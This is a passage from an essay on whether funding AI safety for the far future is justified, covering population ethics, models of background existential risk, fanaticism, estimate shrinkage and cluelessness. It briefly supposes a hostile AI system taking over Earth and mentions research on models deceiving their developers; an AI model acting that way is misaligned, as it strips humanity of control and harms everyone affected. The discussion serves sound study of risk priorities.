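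On most of the views in the table, preventing disempowerment is nearly as high a priority as preventing extinction, or a higher one. Someone can therefore doubt the total view and still want donors to fund work on AI takeover, though perhaps not the same projects that a supporter of the total view would choose.

### Why philosophers cannot simply pick a better view

Karnofsky's dialogue uses three imaginary worlds to show how reasonable judgments can conflict. In World A, five billion future people have lives at 8 out of 10. In World B, five billion people are at 8.1 and another five billion are at 7. World C has ten billion people, all at 8. B seems better than A, because its first five billion people are slightly happier and the other five billion also have good lives. C seems better than B, because the worse-off half gains much more than the better-off half loses. So C must be better than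 A, although the only difference is that C has five billion more people.

The same steps lead towards the repugnant conclusion. If everyone in C is at 7.7 instead of 8, C still looks better than B, because everyone is equal and the average is above B's 7.55. C has twice as many people as A, and each life is 0.3 points worse. After 24 rounds there are about 84 quadrillion people at 0.8, though no single step seemed wrong. To avoid this conclusion, one has to deny that adding good lives while helping everyone else is an improvement, that the more equal and happier population is better, or that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next.

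Gustaf Arrhenius proved general results of this kind in his doctoral thesis (Arrhenius 2000), which shows that no theory of population can meet all of several conditions that look weak and obvious. This makes the repugnant conclusion less damaging to the total view in particular. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) point out in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that the conclusion is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters, since each way of avoiding it has implausible results of its own.

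*Some possibilities in population axiology* (Thomas 2018) argues that the theorems do not prove what they are meant to, partly because some rely on a condition that is only supposedly egalitarian. Lexical views, on which enough excellent lives outweigh any number of mediocre ones, can also avoid Arrhenius's theorems. His proofs assume that a series of small steps connects the best lives to the worst, and lexical views can deny this. Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* proves similar theorems about gambles that apply to lexical views too. Thornley thinks gambles are what matter in practice, because every real action has some chance of leading to more than one population. He would keep the total view and accept the repugnant conclusion.

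*Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) suggests more modestly that bounded versions of all the conditions may be compatible, and that this may be enough for judging policies. It may well be enough for climate policy over a few centuries. It may not be enough for arguments that count 10²⁴ or 10⁴⁵ future lives, because a theory that works only within limits could fail at those sizes.

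### Betting on the view with the most at stake

Donors have to act before philosophers agree on which view is right. One proposal, which Greaves and Ord call expected moral value, is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and weight each view by its probability when calculating expected value. They find this approach very plausible. They show that when future populations are large enough, the total view "overpowers" the others, so the approach tends to recommend what the total view recommends, even for someone who thinks that view is probably false.

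For example, suppose releasing a new AI system would add 10 points to the life of each of the 8 billion people alive and raise the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If only present people count, the release gains about 80 billion points, and the extra risk subtracts very little. On the total view, with 100 trillion future lives at 80 points each, the extra risk subtracts an expected 800 billion points, so the release does net harm of 720 billion. Someone who gives the total view a 10% chance and the present-people view 90% should be indifferent to the release. With 10¹⁸ future lives instead, any credence in the total view above one in 100,000 rules it out.

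All this assumes that a point on one view is worth the same as a point on another. That is a fairly natural assumption for these two views, since both assign the same value to a year of life for a living person and differ only in who counts. The average view is harder to put on the same scale. Greaves and Ord give an example that compares four people with a welfare of 50 each to sixteen people with a welfare of 25 each. The second population is better by 200 points on the total view, and the first is better by 25 points on the average view. With equal credence in both views, the second population comes out ahead. But the average view's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all its values by a million would not change how it ranks outcomes, but it would put the first population ahead overall.

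Several philosophers conclude that no common scale exists, in which case the calculation has no answer. Greaves and Ord reject this but admit some sympathy with readers who distrust the whole method because the total view overpowers the others. Another reason for distrust is that some views put even more at stake than the total view, such as one on which extreme suffering counts a million times as much as happiness. If high stakes settle the matter, a donor with a small credence in that view might have to worry about suffering risks above all, and quite possibly stop funding the prevention of extinction. Supporters of the total view can reply that this suffering-focused view deserves very little credence, but they then have to explain why low credence disqualifies that view when it did not disqualify theirs.

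### What donors and their staff have said

Karnofsky has written more about his population ethics than anyone else at a large AI safety funder has about theirs. In *Future-proof ethics* (2022), he looks for principles that will still seem right after much moral progress. He settles on three: derive ethics from a few principles instead of judging case by case, seek the greatest good for the greatest number, and count every being that can feel pleasure or suffering. He finds the combination powerful but does not "unreservedly endorse" it, and he compromises between it and common sense.

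Utilitarian Holden also counts people who may never exist. Like Greaves and MacAskill, he concludes that a tiny cut in extinction risk does more good than preventing all the deaths that even a very successful donor could prevent today. His opponent answers that he did not start giving in order to make more people possible. Karnofsky sympathises with both. If he had $1 billion to give away and these were the only arguments for reducing existential risk, he writes, he would spend "a chunk" of it on that cause but probably not most of it. He finds another reason for working on AI more convincing, which is that the risks are very large and very neglected, so they would deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people they affect.

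In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, said the longtermist side of the organisation's giving was trying to "lean into" the implications of total utilitarianism. Supporters of the near-termist side, she said, might doubt the total view, doubt that anyone can affect existential risk, or dislike working without feedback, but she did not think that side had the opposite theory. She added that this was her own account and that colleagues would put it differently.

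Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, ran its near-termist side in 2021 and argued for near-termist giving in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. He was very sympathetic to the idea that most ethical value lies in the far future, but he doubted that this should guide action, because our ability to predict and influence the far future may be very limited. Malaria nets save lives, and donors can see whether they work and buy better ones. His argument did not depend on a person-affecting view, whose implications he called "totally crazy (to me)". He also said that the longtermist team was underspending its budget because it did not know where to put the money, though the recent growth in AI grants has made that criticism out of date.

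Berger gives some weight to the view, which he said many people hold, that future people should be better off on average, regardless of how many of them there are. He described it as a colloquial intuition that does not turn into a clean philosophical position. Taken literally, it is close to Non-Utilitarian Holden's repair and would make permanent disempowerment a much greater concern than the loss of future generations, though Berger did not draw that conclusion himself.

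These statements by employees are partly about their private opinions, and they do not show what Moskovitz and Tuna believe about people who do not yet exist. Critics often infer from the size of the AI budget that its funders must accept the total view. Cotra's description of the longtermist side gives this inference some support. Within effective altruism, EJT (2024) writes in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* that if such views are true, the movement is probably spending far too much on existential risk. That is a claim about what would justify the spending, and it holds only if the benefits to people alive now are too small to justify it by themselves. Karnofsky thinks those benefits are large enough to justify it.

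## Whether lowering risk now secures a long future

The formula that ranks extinction far above other disasters assumes that no later danger will cut the future short. That depends on background risk, the existential risk that remains in later periods no matter what anyone does to reduce risk now.

Toby Ord examined this assumption years before he estimated the risk for the next century at one in six. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), he found that on a simple and natural model the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Sittler set out Ord's model in detail and extended it in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), which is also cited under the name Tom Adamczewski. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, later used the same model to criticise longtermism. He accepts the total view and expected value for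 the sake of argument, so his objection applies even if longtermists are right about population ethics.

### The simple model

Suppose every century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in each one. Nothing of value comes after extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, which has a probability of 1 − r for this century, (1 − r)² for the next, and so on. The expected value of the future is then

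v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now a donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it brings v for the century itself plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The donor has therefore gained

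fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and even removing it completely is worth only one century. A higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens the expected future in proportion, so the two effects cancel out. Sittler quotes Ord's comment that there is "no sweet spot" between high and low risk.

For a reduction measured in basis points, the gain is the reduction multiplied by v/r. If the risk is 20% per century forever, taking one basis point off this century's risk adds 0.0001 × v/0.2, or 0.0005v. If the risk is instead 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after it, surviving this century is worth 10,000v, and the same reduction adds 1v, which is 2,000 times as much.

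Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate is a hundred trillion future people, or ten billion lives per century for ten thousand centuries. Assuming that extinction risk averages about 0.01% per century once the present danger is over gives the same figure, so the estimate may be less cautious than it looks.

This changes the ranking of the three imaginary $10 million grants compared earlier. With a hundred trillion future people, the AI safety grant saves 10 million lives in expectation, five times as many as the defence against a recoverable virus. With a constant 20% risk, the AI grant saves about 5,000. That is still twice as many as bednets, but the virus grant now saves 400 times as many lives as the AI grant, because all the deaths it prevents would happen this century.

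### When pessimism weakens the case

People who urge donors to prevent extinction often argue both that the risk is alarmingly high and that the stakes are astronomical. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that the first claim undermines the second. On the simple model, reducing the risk by one basis point is worth a hundred times as much if the risk is 0.2% per century as it is if the risk is 20%.

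Pessimism about this century alone does not lower the value of reducing risk. In the version where risk later falls to 0.01%, a reduction of one basis point now is worth 1v whether this century's risk is 20% or 2%, because only the later risk determines how long the future is. High risk now may even strengthen the case for reducing it, since it is probably easier to take a basis point off a large risk than off a tiny one. Pessimism does lower that value when the reasons for it also apply to later centuries. Most pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented technologies that could destroy humanity. Future technologies will probably be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk could go up.

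In a second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examines some well-known estimates, including Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, even if humanity stays on Earth with a population of one billion for a billion years. The calculation is correct if the reduction applies to the total risk over all ten million centuries. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must average less than about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%, and people alive now have little control over whether their distant descendants achieve it.

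Thorstad's other main example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of preventing extinction from engineered or accidental pandemics. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut that risk by 1% of its value, with a million years of human life at stake. One of their three ways of estimating the risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. That figure rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 when Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century and assumes that the spending lowers the risk only in this century. Even the most favourable of the three estimates becomes $250 to $1,000, while he puts the best global health charities at about $100.

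The last mistake Thorstad discusses is counting how many people a planet could hold instead of how many are likely to be born. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. On that path, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even with no existential risk. With 30 billion future people, the $10 million AI grant would save about 3,000 future lives, hardly more than bednets would. Thorstad also cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that wars and famines in the coming decades could change the number of future lives by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction. If so, disasters that people recover from would no longer be negligible by comparison.

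I would not put much weight on a projection that holds the fertility rate steady for two thousand years, and Thorstad himself invites readers to be uncertain about it. The projection also leaves out digital minds, which might copy themselves regardless of how many children humans have. But nobody has much evidence for the enormous populations either.

### A short period of danger

The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that some civilisations learn to control their technology in time and others perish. *High risk, low reward* gives a formula for the value of reducing risk under this hypothesis. The table applies the formula to a reduction of one basis point in this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20% per century while the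 danger lasts.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01v | 0.004v | 0.002v | 0.0006v | 0.0005v |
| 0.1% | 0.1v | 0.04v | 0.014v | 0.002v | 0.0005v |
| 0.01% | 1v | 0.4v | 0.13v | 0.015v | 0.0005v |

Lowering risk now secures a long future only if the period of danger is short and the safety afterwards is extreme. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of reaching the safe period, so most of the value of getting there disappears. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

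### How long the benefit lasts

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a more flexible version of the model, which Muñoz Morán describes in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. It uses years instead of centuries and lets the user choose how long an intervention keeps reducing risk. A law limiting AI computing power, for example, might last five years before a new government repeals it. In his worked example, annual risk is about 0.22% for a century, which adds up to 20%, and then falls to 0.01%. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. If annual risk instead stayed at about 0.22% after the century, the same reduction would be worth about 2.5 years.

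His results for different assumptions are extremely far apart. For an intervention that removes a ten-thousandth of the existing risk for five years, they include:

| | Each year equally valuable | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Risk stays constant | About 4 hours | About 4 months |
| Time of perils | About 3 days | About 55,000 years |

The time of perils alone multiplies the value of reducing risk now by 18, and cubic growth alone multiplies it by nearly 700. Together they multiply it by about 110 million, because growth is worth most when people survive long enough to benefit from it. A second dangerous period lowers the time-of-perils figures by only about a fifth, so the case for reducing risk now still holds if there is one more crisis, but not if crises recur endlessly.

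Muñoz Morán suspects that few interventions reduce risk for more than fifty years. Ord was more hopeful. He thought that experience with arms control might help with later technologies, and that stable institutions could deal with new risks as they arose. Even so, if the risk would otherwise stay at 20% per century, an intervention that cut it by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, in every future century would be worth only five ninths of a century.

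Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), asks how quickly the effects of present acts fade. He compares two grants of $1 million. One would fund global health programmes and provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The other would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. After that, the second grant would stop making a difference if humanity died out anyway, or if it had already died out and another intelligent species evolved or arrived from elsewhere. The constant chance of such an event works like a discount rate on the grant's benefits, although Tarsney counts future lives in full.

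In one version of Tarsney's model, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, so the value of the future grows with the cube of time. Thorstad reports that the longtermist grant is then the better choice if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If each colony instead takes a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, the risk has to be below about 0.15%. Tarsney mostly chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, so these limits may be too strict, but they are still far below 20%.

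In Tarsney's second version, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. When he allows for uncertainty about which version is right and about the numbers in each, the case for longtermism becomes much more robust. But on some plausible views, it then depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

### Reasons to expect safer centuries

Thorstad considers several reasons to think the danger will pass, one of which is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but he gives few details of how this would reduce the risk. Thorstad points out that the largest countries already hold a sizeable share of the world's people, with at least two holding more than 15% each. He calculates that uniting such countries under one government would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to whoever was in charge. If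 the risk fell in proportion, it would drop from 20% to 1%, which the table shows would achieve little.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more substantial argument from economics. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, risk first rises and then falls towards zero if society divides its resources in the best way. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts two of its assumptions. The first is that risk comes from consumption. Most pessimists worry instead about new technology, and safety research can itself be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it. The second is that societies divide their resources in the best way. They don't, because each country would rather let others pay for safety, which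 is part of why longtermists call the work neglected.

Space settlement, the reply most people think of, cannot be the reason to expect a short period of danger. If humanity lived on many planets, no single asteroid or volcano could kill everyone, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand. A hostile AI system that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars too, and so could a group determined to spread a virus. Settlements light years apart might have time to prepare, but building them will take millennia. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of lasting another 5,000 years. Settlement could still keep the risk low for a civilisation that had already become fairly safe by other means.

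Donors to AI safety have a better reply. If people manage to build powerful AI systems that do what they should, those systems might detect new viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. The danger could then end this century, because surviving the arrival of AI would itself make later centuries safe. Thorstad attributes a version of this argument to Bostrom, in which AI puts civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He leaves it aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. That is a fair reason, but his case against the time of perils therefore omits the argument most relevant to these donors.

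I find the first half of the reply plausible and the second half hard to assess. It is easier to believe that an AI system could protect people for fifty years than that it could keep the risk near 0.01% per century for thousands of centuries, as the example requires. That risk includes the chance that the system itself fails or is taken over by people who would misuse it. If several governments and companies have safe AI systems and none of them is in charge, new weapons may keep appearing. If one of them is in charge, it has the kind of power that could make permanent disempowerment possible. Anyone who believes that an AI tyranny could last a million years should also take lasting AI protection seriously, though there is equally little evidence for either.

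### Growth and small credences

A supporter of the ranking could drop the assumption of low risk and argue instead that later centuries will be worth far more than this one. *High risk, low reward* tests this argument too. If risk stays at 20% and value grows with the cube of time, cutting risk by one basis point is worth about 0.3v instead of 0.0005v. The $10 million AI grant then saves the equivalent of 3 million lives and again ranks above the virus grant.

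So growth in the value of each century can make the AI grant highly valuable without a time of perils, but that growth has to start almost at once. The next century would have to be worth eight times as much as this one, and the tenth a thousand times as much. If the growth began a thousand years from now, humanity would have only an 11% chance of reaching it, and the grant's value would fall back to roughly 300,000 lives. Digital minds might make such early growth possible, but human population growth almost certainly will not, since demographers expect the population to peak this century at no more than 11 or 12 billion.

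The reply I find most persuasive only requires people to give the time of perils some probability. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk per century falls to 0.01% after this century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Reducing this century's risk by one basis point is then worth about 0.0105v, which is 21 times its value under constant risk, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance. It would be odd to be 99.9% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever.

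Beckstead argued that nobody should put the chance of surviving for a billion years below 1%. Sittler answers that this sounds modest only because it treats a billion years as a single event. A billion years is ten million centuries, and an independent risk of just one in a million in each would bring the chance of surviving them all well below 1%. How independent the risks are depends on where they come from. If a few causes such as war and pandemics account for most of the danger, then surviving a thousand centuries would be strong evidence that people had dealt with them. If each new technology brings a new danger, past survival is much less reassuring. Even if new technologies eventually stop appearing, 500 of them with a 1% risk each would leave humanity about a 0.7% chance of surviving them all.

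Even a fair-sized credence in the time of perils may not restore the original ranking. At a credence of 1%, the AI grant saves about 105,000 lives in expectation, which is about 40 times as many as bednets but a twentieth as many as the virus grant. The donor would need a credence of about 20% for the AI grant to match the virus grant. If later risk fell to one in a million per century, a credence of 0.2% would be enough, though the donor would then be relying on a smaller chance of a much larger benefit.

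## Very small probabilities and effects that cannot be measured

A donor who funds AI safety for the sake of the far future bets on a small chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe, and often on a further small chance that a long and safe future follows. Some critics would refuse such a bet even if they trusted the odds. Others think the odds are guesses and that nobody can tell whether a given grant makes extinction less likely or more likely.

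### The mugger and the devil

Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some payoff is so large that a gamble on it is better than the sure good. Expected value theory implies this whenever value has no upper limit. On this theory, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁸ lives is better than saving a million lives for certain.

Pascal's mugging shows how someone could exploit this. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a huge number of people if he doesn't get it. His victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty. But whatever nonzero probability the victim gives it, the stranger can name a number of people large enough to make paying the better choice in expectation.

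*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bednets and save one life for certain, or pay for research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives, so it has the higher expected value even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Donors to AI safety have reason to worry about this, because the reasoning that ranks AI safety above bednets also ranks positronium research above AI safety. According to a summary of Wilkinson's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greaves and MacAskill think objections to fanaticism are among the strongest counterarguments to strong longtermism.

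Refusing to chase tiny probabilities of enormous value has unwelcome implications. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That looks like a good trade, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

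There are only three ways to respond to the devil. A reckless theory implies accepting every trade, which is roughly what Wilkinson means by fanaticism. A timid theory implies refusing at least one, even though the payoff could grow without limit in exchange for a tiny loss of probability. The third option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first, which means rejecting the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

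The natural way to be timid is to say that value has a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on this view, if enough good things have already happened in remote galaxies, the universe is close to its ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty here would be a trivial improvement. A ceiling can also make people absurdly cautious. If a coin toss gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails, someone near the ceiling would refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if it meant one extra second of misery on tails.

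Reckless theories have problems too. They imply that a gamble can be better than every one of its possible results, so a person would always want to trade the winnings for another go. They also imply that any chance of an infinite payoff is better than every finite good.

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the lesser evil. He thinks the intuition against it deserves little trust, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that a person lives only once and will not get enough tries for long-shot bets to pay off. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so if all of them maximise expected value, some of the long shots will succeed.

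That reply works for separate gambles, such as a thousand unrelated medical research projects. It is weaker for AI safety, where thousands of grants all bear on one event, the arrival of powerful AI. Humanity will go through that event only once, so good and bad outcomes won't average out.

### Is AI risk a long shot?

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the naturalist Buffon later drew the line at one in ten thousand. One difficulty is that any outcome becomes improbable if described in enough detail. In a coin toss for ten years of life, the probability of winning is one half, but each exact way those years might go has a probability close to zero.

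Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having it ignore only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Even then, the rule depends too heavily on an arbitrary threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold counts as no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it.

Whether such a rule would exclude AI safety depends on what the donor applies it to. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI and assumes that smaller sums reduce it proportionally less. It compares their 0.1% figure for the risk of catastrophe with Ord's 10%.

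| Money spent | Chance of preventing the catastrophe if the risk is 0.1% | Chance if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Buffon would ignore every chance in the table except the last. But donors face the same problem as voters in a large election. If each donor rounds the effect of their own $10 million grant down to zero, nobody funds a $1 billion programme made up of a hundred such grants, even if they all agree it is worth having.

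A better answer is that the rule concerns improbable outcomes, while a grant slightly changes the probability of an outcome that may be quite likely. If extinction from AI has a 10% chance, it is well above any sensible threshold, so the rule gives no reason to ignore a grant that lowers the chance to 9.999%. The mugger's threat is different because the disaster he describes is extremely improbable whether or not anyone pays him.

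The rule does reduce the number of future lives that count, though. It might exclude galaxies full of digital minds and the 10⁴⁵ lives they add. It would probably keep the hundred trillion future people that come from a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years on Earth, since 0.1% is above even Buffon's threshold. In a Global Priorities Institute working paper, Petra Kosonen likewise argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism.

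AI safety is not a case of Pascal's mugging for anyone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at several per cent, though it may be one for someone who puts it at one in a billion and supports the work only because the future is so large. Which description fits depends on how much evidence there is that the risk is several per cent and that money can reduce it.

### Shrinking rough estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky criticised people who multiply several guesses together and treat the result as the expected value. He did not object to maximising expected value itself.

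Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. Three good reviews could easily be luck, and most restaurants aren't perfect. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for this by starting every beer with ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with one five-star review then scores about 3.8, while a beer with a hundred scores about 4.9.

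Karnofsky wanted donors to do the same with charities. They should start from a prior, which is what they would expect of a charity before seeing the estimate, and move away from it only as far as the quality of the estimate justifies. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, the adjusted figure is an average weighted by precision:

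adjusted estimate = (m/s² + E/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, E is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. When m = 0 and s = 1, the formula reduces to E/(1 + e²).

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

An estimate of 100 with an error of 50 therefore shrinks to about 0.04, and a modest but reliable estimate ends up well above it. In the last two rows, the error is as large as the estimate, and the larger estimate ends up with the smaller value. Karnofsky gave this answer to the mugger, arguing that the more people the mugger threatens to harm, the less weight his threat should get. Karnofsky also had in mind charities that work to prevent human extinction, since he had met numerous people who thought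 "any imaginable probability of success" was enough to put those charities first.

The answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has such thin tails that a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than an average one. Using one in the formula therefore more or less assumes that no charity could be 100 times better than usual. Yet some projects have been, and the campaign that eradicated smallpox is a plausible example.

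A less dogmatic prior could allow charities to differ by multiples. Suppose a charity is as likely to be ten times better than the typical one as ten times worse, with larger differences rarer, and an estimate of 100 times better could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the differences between charities and the errors in the estimate are both lognormal, each with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the adjusted estimate has a median of ten times better than typical and an expected value of about 38 times. This is a substantial cut, but it wouldn't put bednets ahead of an AI grant that looked 4,000 times better.

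Donors can also shrink an estimate twice by mistake. Greaves and MacAskill had already chosen a 0.1% risk, well below typical expert judgment, so someone who discounts their result for being too good to be true should not count that caution again. Karnofsky admits that he has no formal way to choose the prior, because it isn't clear whether to compare a charity with others of its kind, with all charities or with everything people do for others. His later work at Open Philanthropy suggests that he did not think shrinkage ruled out longtermist giving.

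Estimates also need shrinking because people who compare many options and choose the one with the highest estimate tend to choose one whose estimate was too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) names this effect and shows that it happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average.

Suppose three grants are worth nothing, and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85. With a hundred worthless grants, the highest estimate will average about 2.5.

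If every estimate were equally rough, the curse would make donors too optimistic without changing which grant they should choose. But estimates for AI safety are much rougher than estimates for bednets, so they are more likely to be far too high, and a donor who searches every cause for the largest number is likely to pick one of them. The remedy is again to shrink each estimate towards what is normal for the group. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions two papers that arrived at this kind of correction within a year of each other. The correction works best when past results show how widely true values vary. Such results exist for bednet charities but not for preventing extinction.

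### When a grant could make things worse

A positive estimate stays positive however far it shrinks towards zero. The cluelessness objection is that donors may not know whether the effect is positive or negative.

Any act has countless unforeseeable effects. Helping an old lady across the road holds up a car, which changes when two people meet and which child they have, and that child's grandson may become a dictator. James Lenman argued that people who judge acts by their consequences are therefore almost entirely clueless about which acts are right. Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* (2016) that in such cases, which she calls simple cluelessness, the unforeseeable effects cancel out. For every story in which helping the old lady produces a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her on the kerb does, so the foreseeable benefit to her determines which act is better.

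Greaves is more troubled by complex cluelessness, where there are good reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects her distinction and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen suggests that when the evidence is this poor, a reasonable person may hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a grant lowers extinction risk by two basis points on some of these probabilities and raises it by one on others. On the decision rule Mogensen considers, an option is ruled out only if some other option is better on every reasonable set of probabilities, so funding the grant and refusing it are both permissible. The same problem applies to bednets, since saving children also affects population, economic growth and politics for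 centuries. A donor who is clueless about AI safety therefore can't claim to know that funding malaria prevention is better for the far future.

AI safety research may have raised the risk it was meant to reduce by speeding up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers worked on the technique partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, and it later helped companies turn erratic language models into products such as ChatGPT. Those products brought in customers and investment, which paid for larger models. Good Ventures' early grant to OpenAI may also have raised the risk, because it supported an organisation that went on to lead the AI race.

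One reasonable reply is that companies wanted useful models anyway and might have found the same methods a year or two later. Another is that systems that obey instructions are less dangerous in some ways, and safety researchers may have more influence from inside the leading companies. The danger also varies between projects. Testing whether a model is deceiving its developers has less commercial value than making it more helpful, although it could reassure customers. Nobody can measure the effect of the safety work, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without it.

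A large future does not help a donor who is unsure whether a grant will lower or raise the risk of extinction. Counting a hundred trillion future people, the $10 million AI grant from the earlier comparison saves 10 million lives in expectation. Suppose instead that it has a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. It then saves one million lives in expectation. If the chances are reversed, it causes one million deaths in expectation, and a future a thousand times larger would make it a thousand times more harmful. The case for the grant therefore depends on a difference of a few percentage points between two guesses.

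### Rules that penalise risk

By expected value, a 50% chance of saving 20 lives is as good as saving 10 for certain. Many people prefer the certainty, and some decision theories allow that preference. One of the best known, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, adjusts the probability of doing well with a function that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. A simple version squares the probability, so a 50% chance counts as 25%.

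If donors apply this rule to the difference their own money makes, long shots lose almost all their value. A one in ten million chance of saving a hundred trillion lives, once squared, counts as one in a hundred trillion, so the AI grant is worth one life, compared with 2,500 for bednets. The rule doesn't remove fanaticism, though, because with 10²⁴ future people the grant would still be worth ten billion lives.

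If donors apply the same rule to how well the world goes, the result reverses, because giving more weight to the worst outcome makes preventing it more valuable. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and the grant raises that chance by one in ten million. Squaring the probabilities before and after the grant gives an increase of 1.8 in ten million, so the grant is worth 18 million lives instead of 10 million.

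Laura Duffy tested rules of both kinds for Rethink Priorities in 2023. She imagined $100 million projects to reduce existential risk and counted only the people who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, so her results don't depend on astronomical numbers. The table converts some of her results from powers of ten. Figures are in roughly years of healthy life per $1,000, adjusted for risk, and a negative figure means the project is worse than doing nothing.

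| Project | Expected value | Averse to wasting money or doing harm (two rules) | Strongly averse to unclear odds | Moderately averse to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: 90% likely to have an effect, which is 90% likely to be good | 188 | 2 to 32 | 126 | 25 |
| Existential risk: 90% likely to have an effect, which is 55% likely to be good | 200 | −63 to −40 | 40 | 25 |
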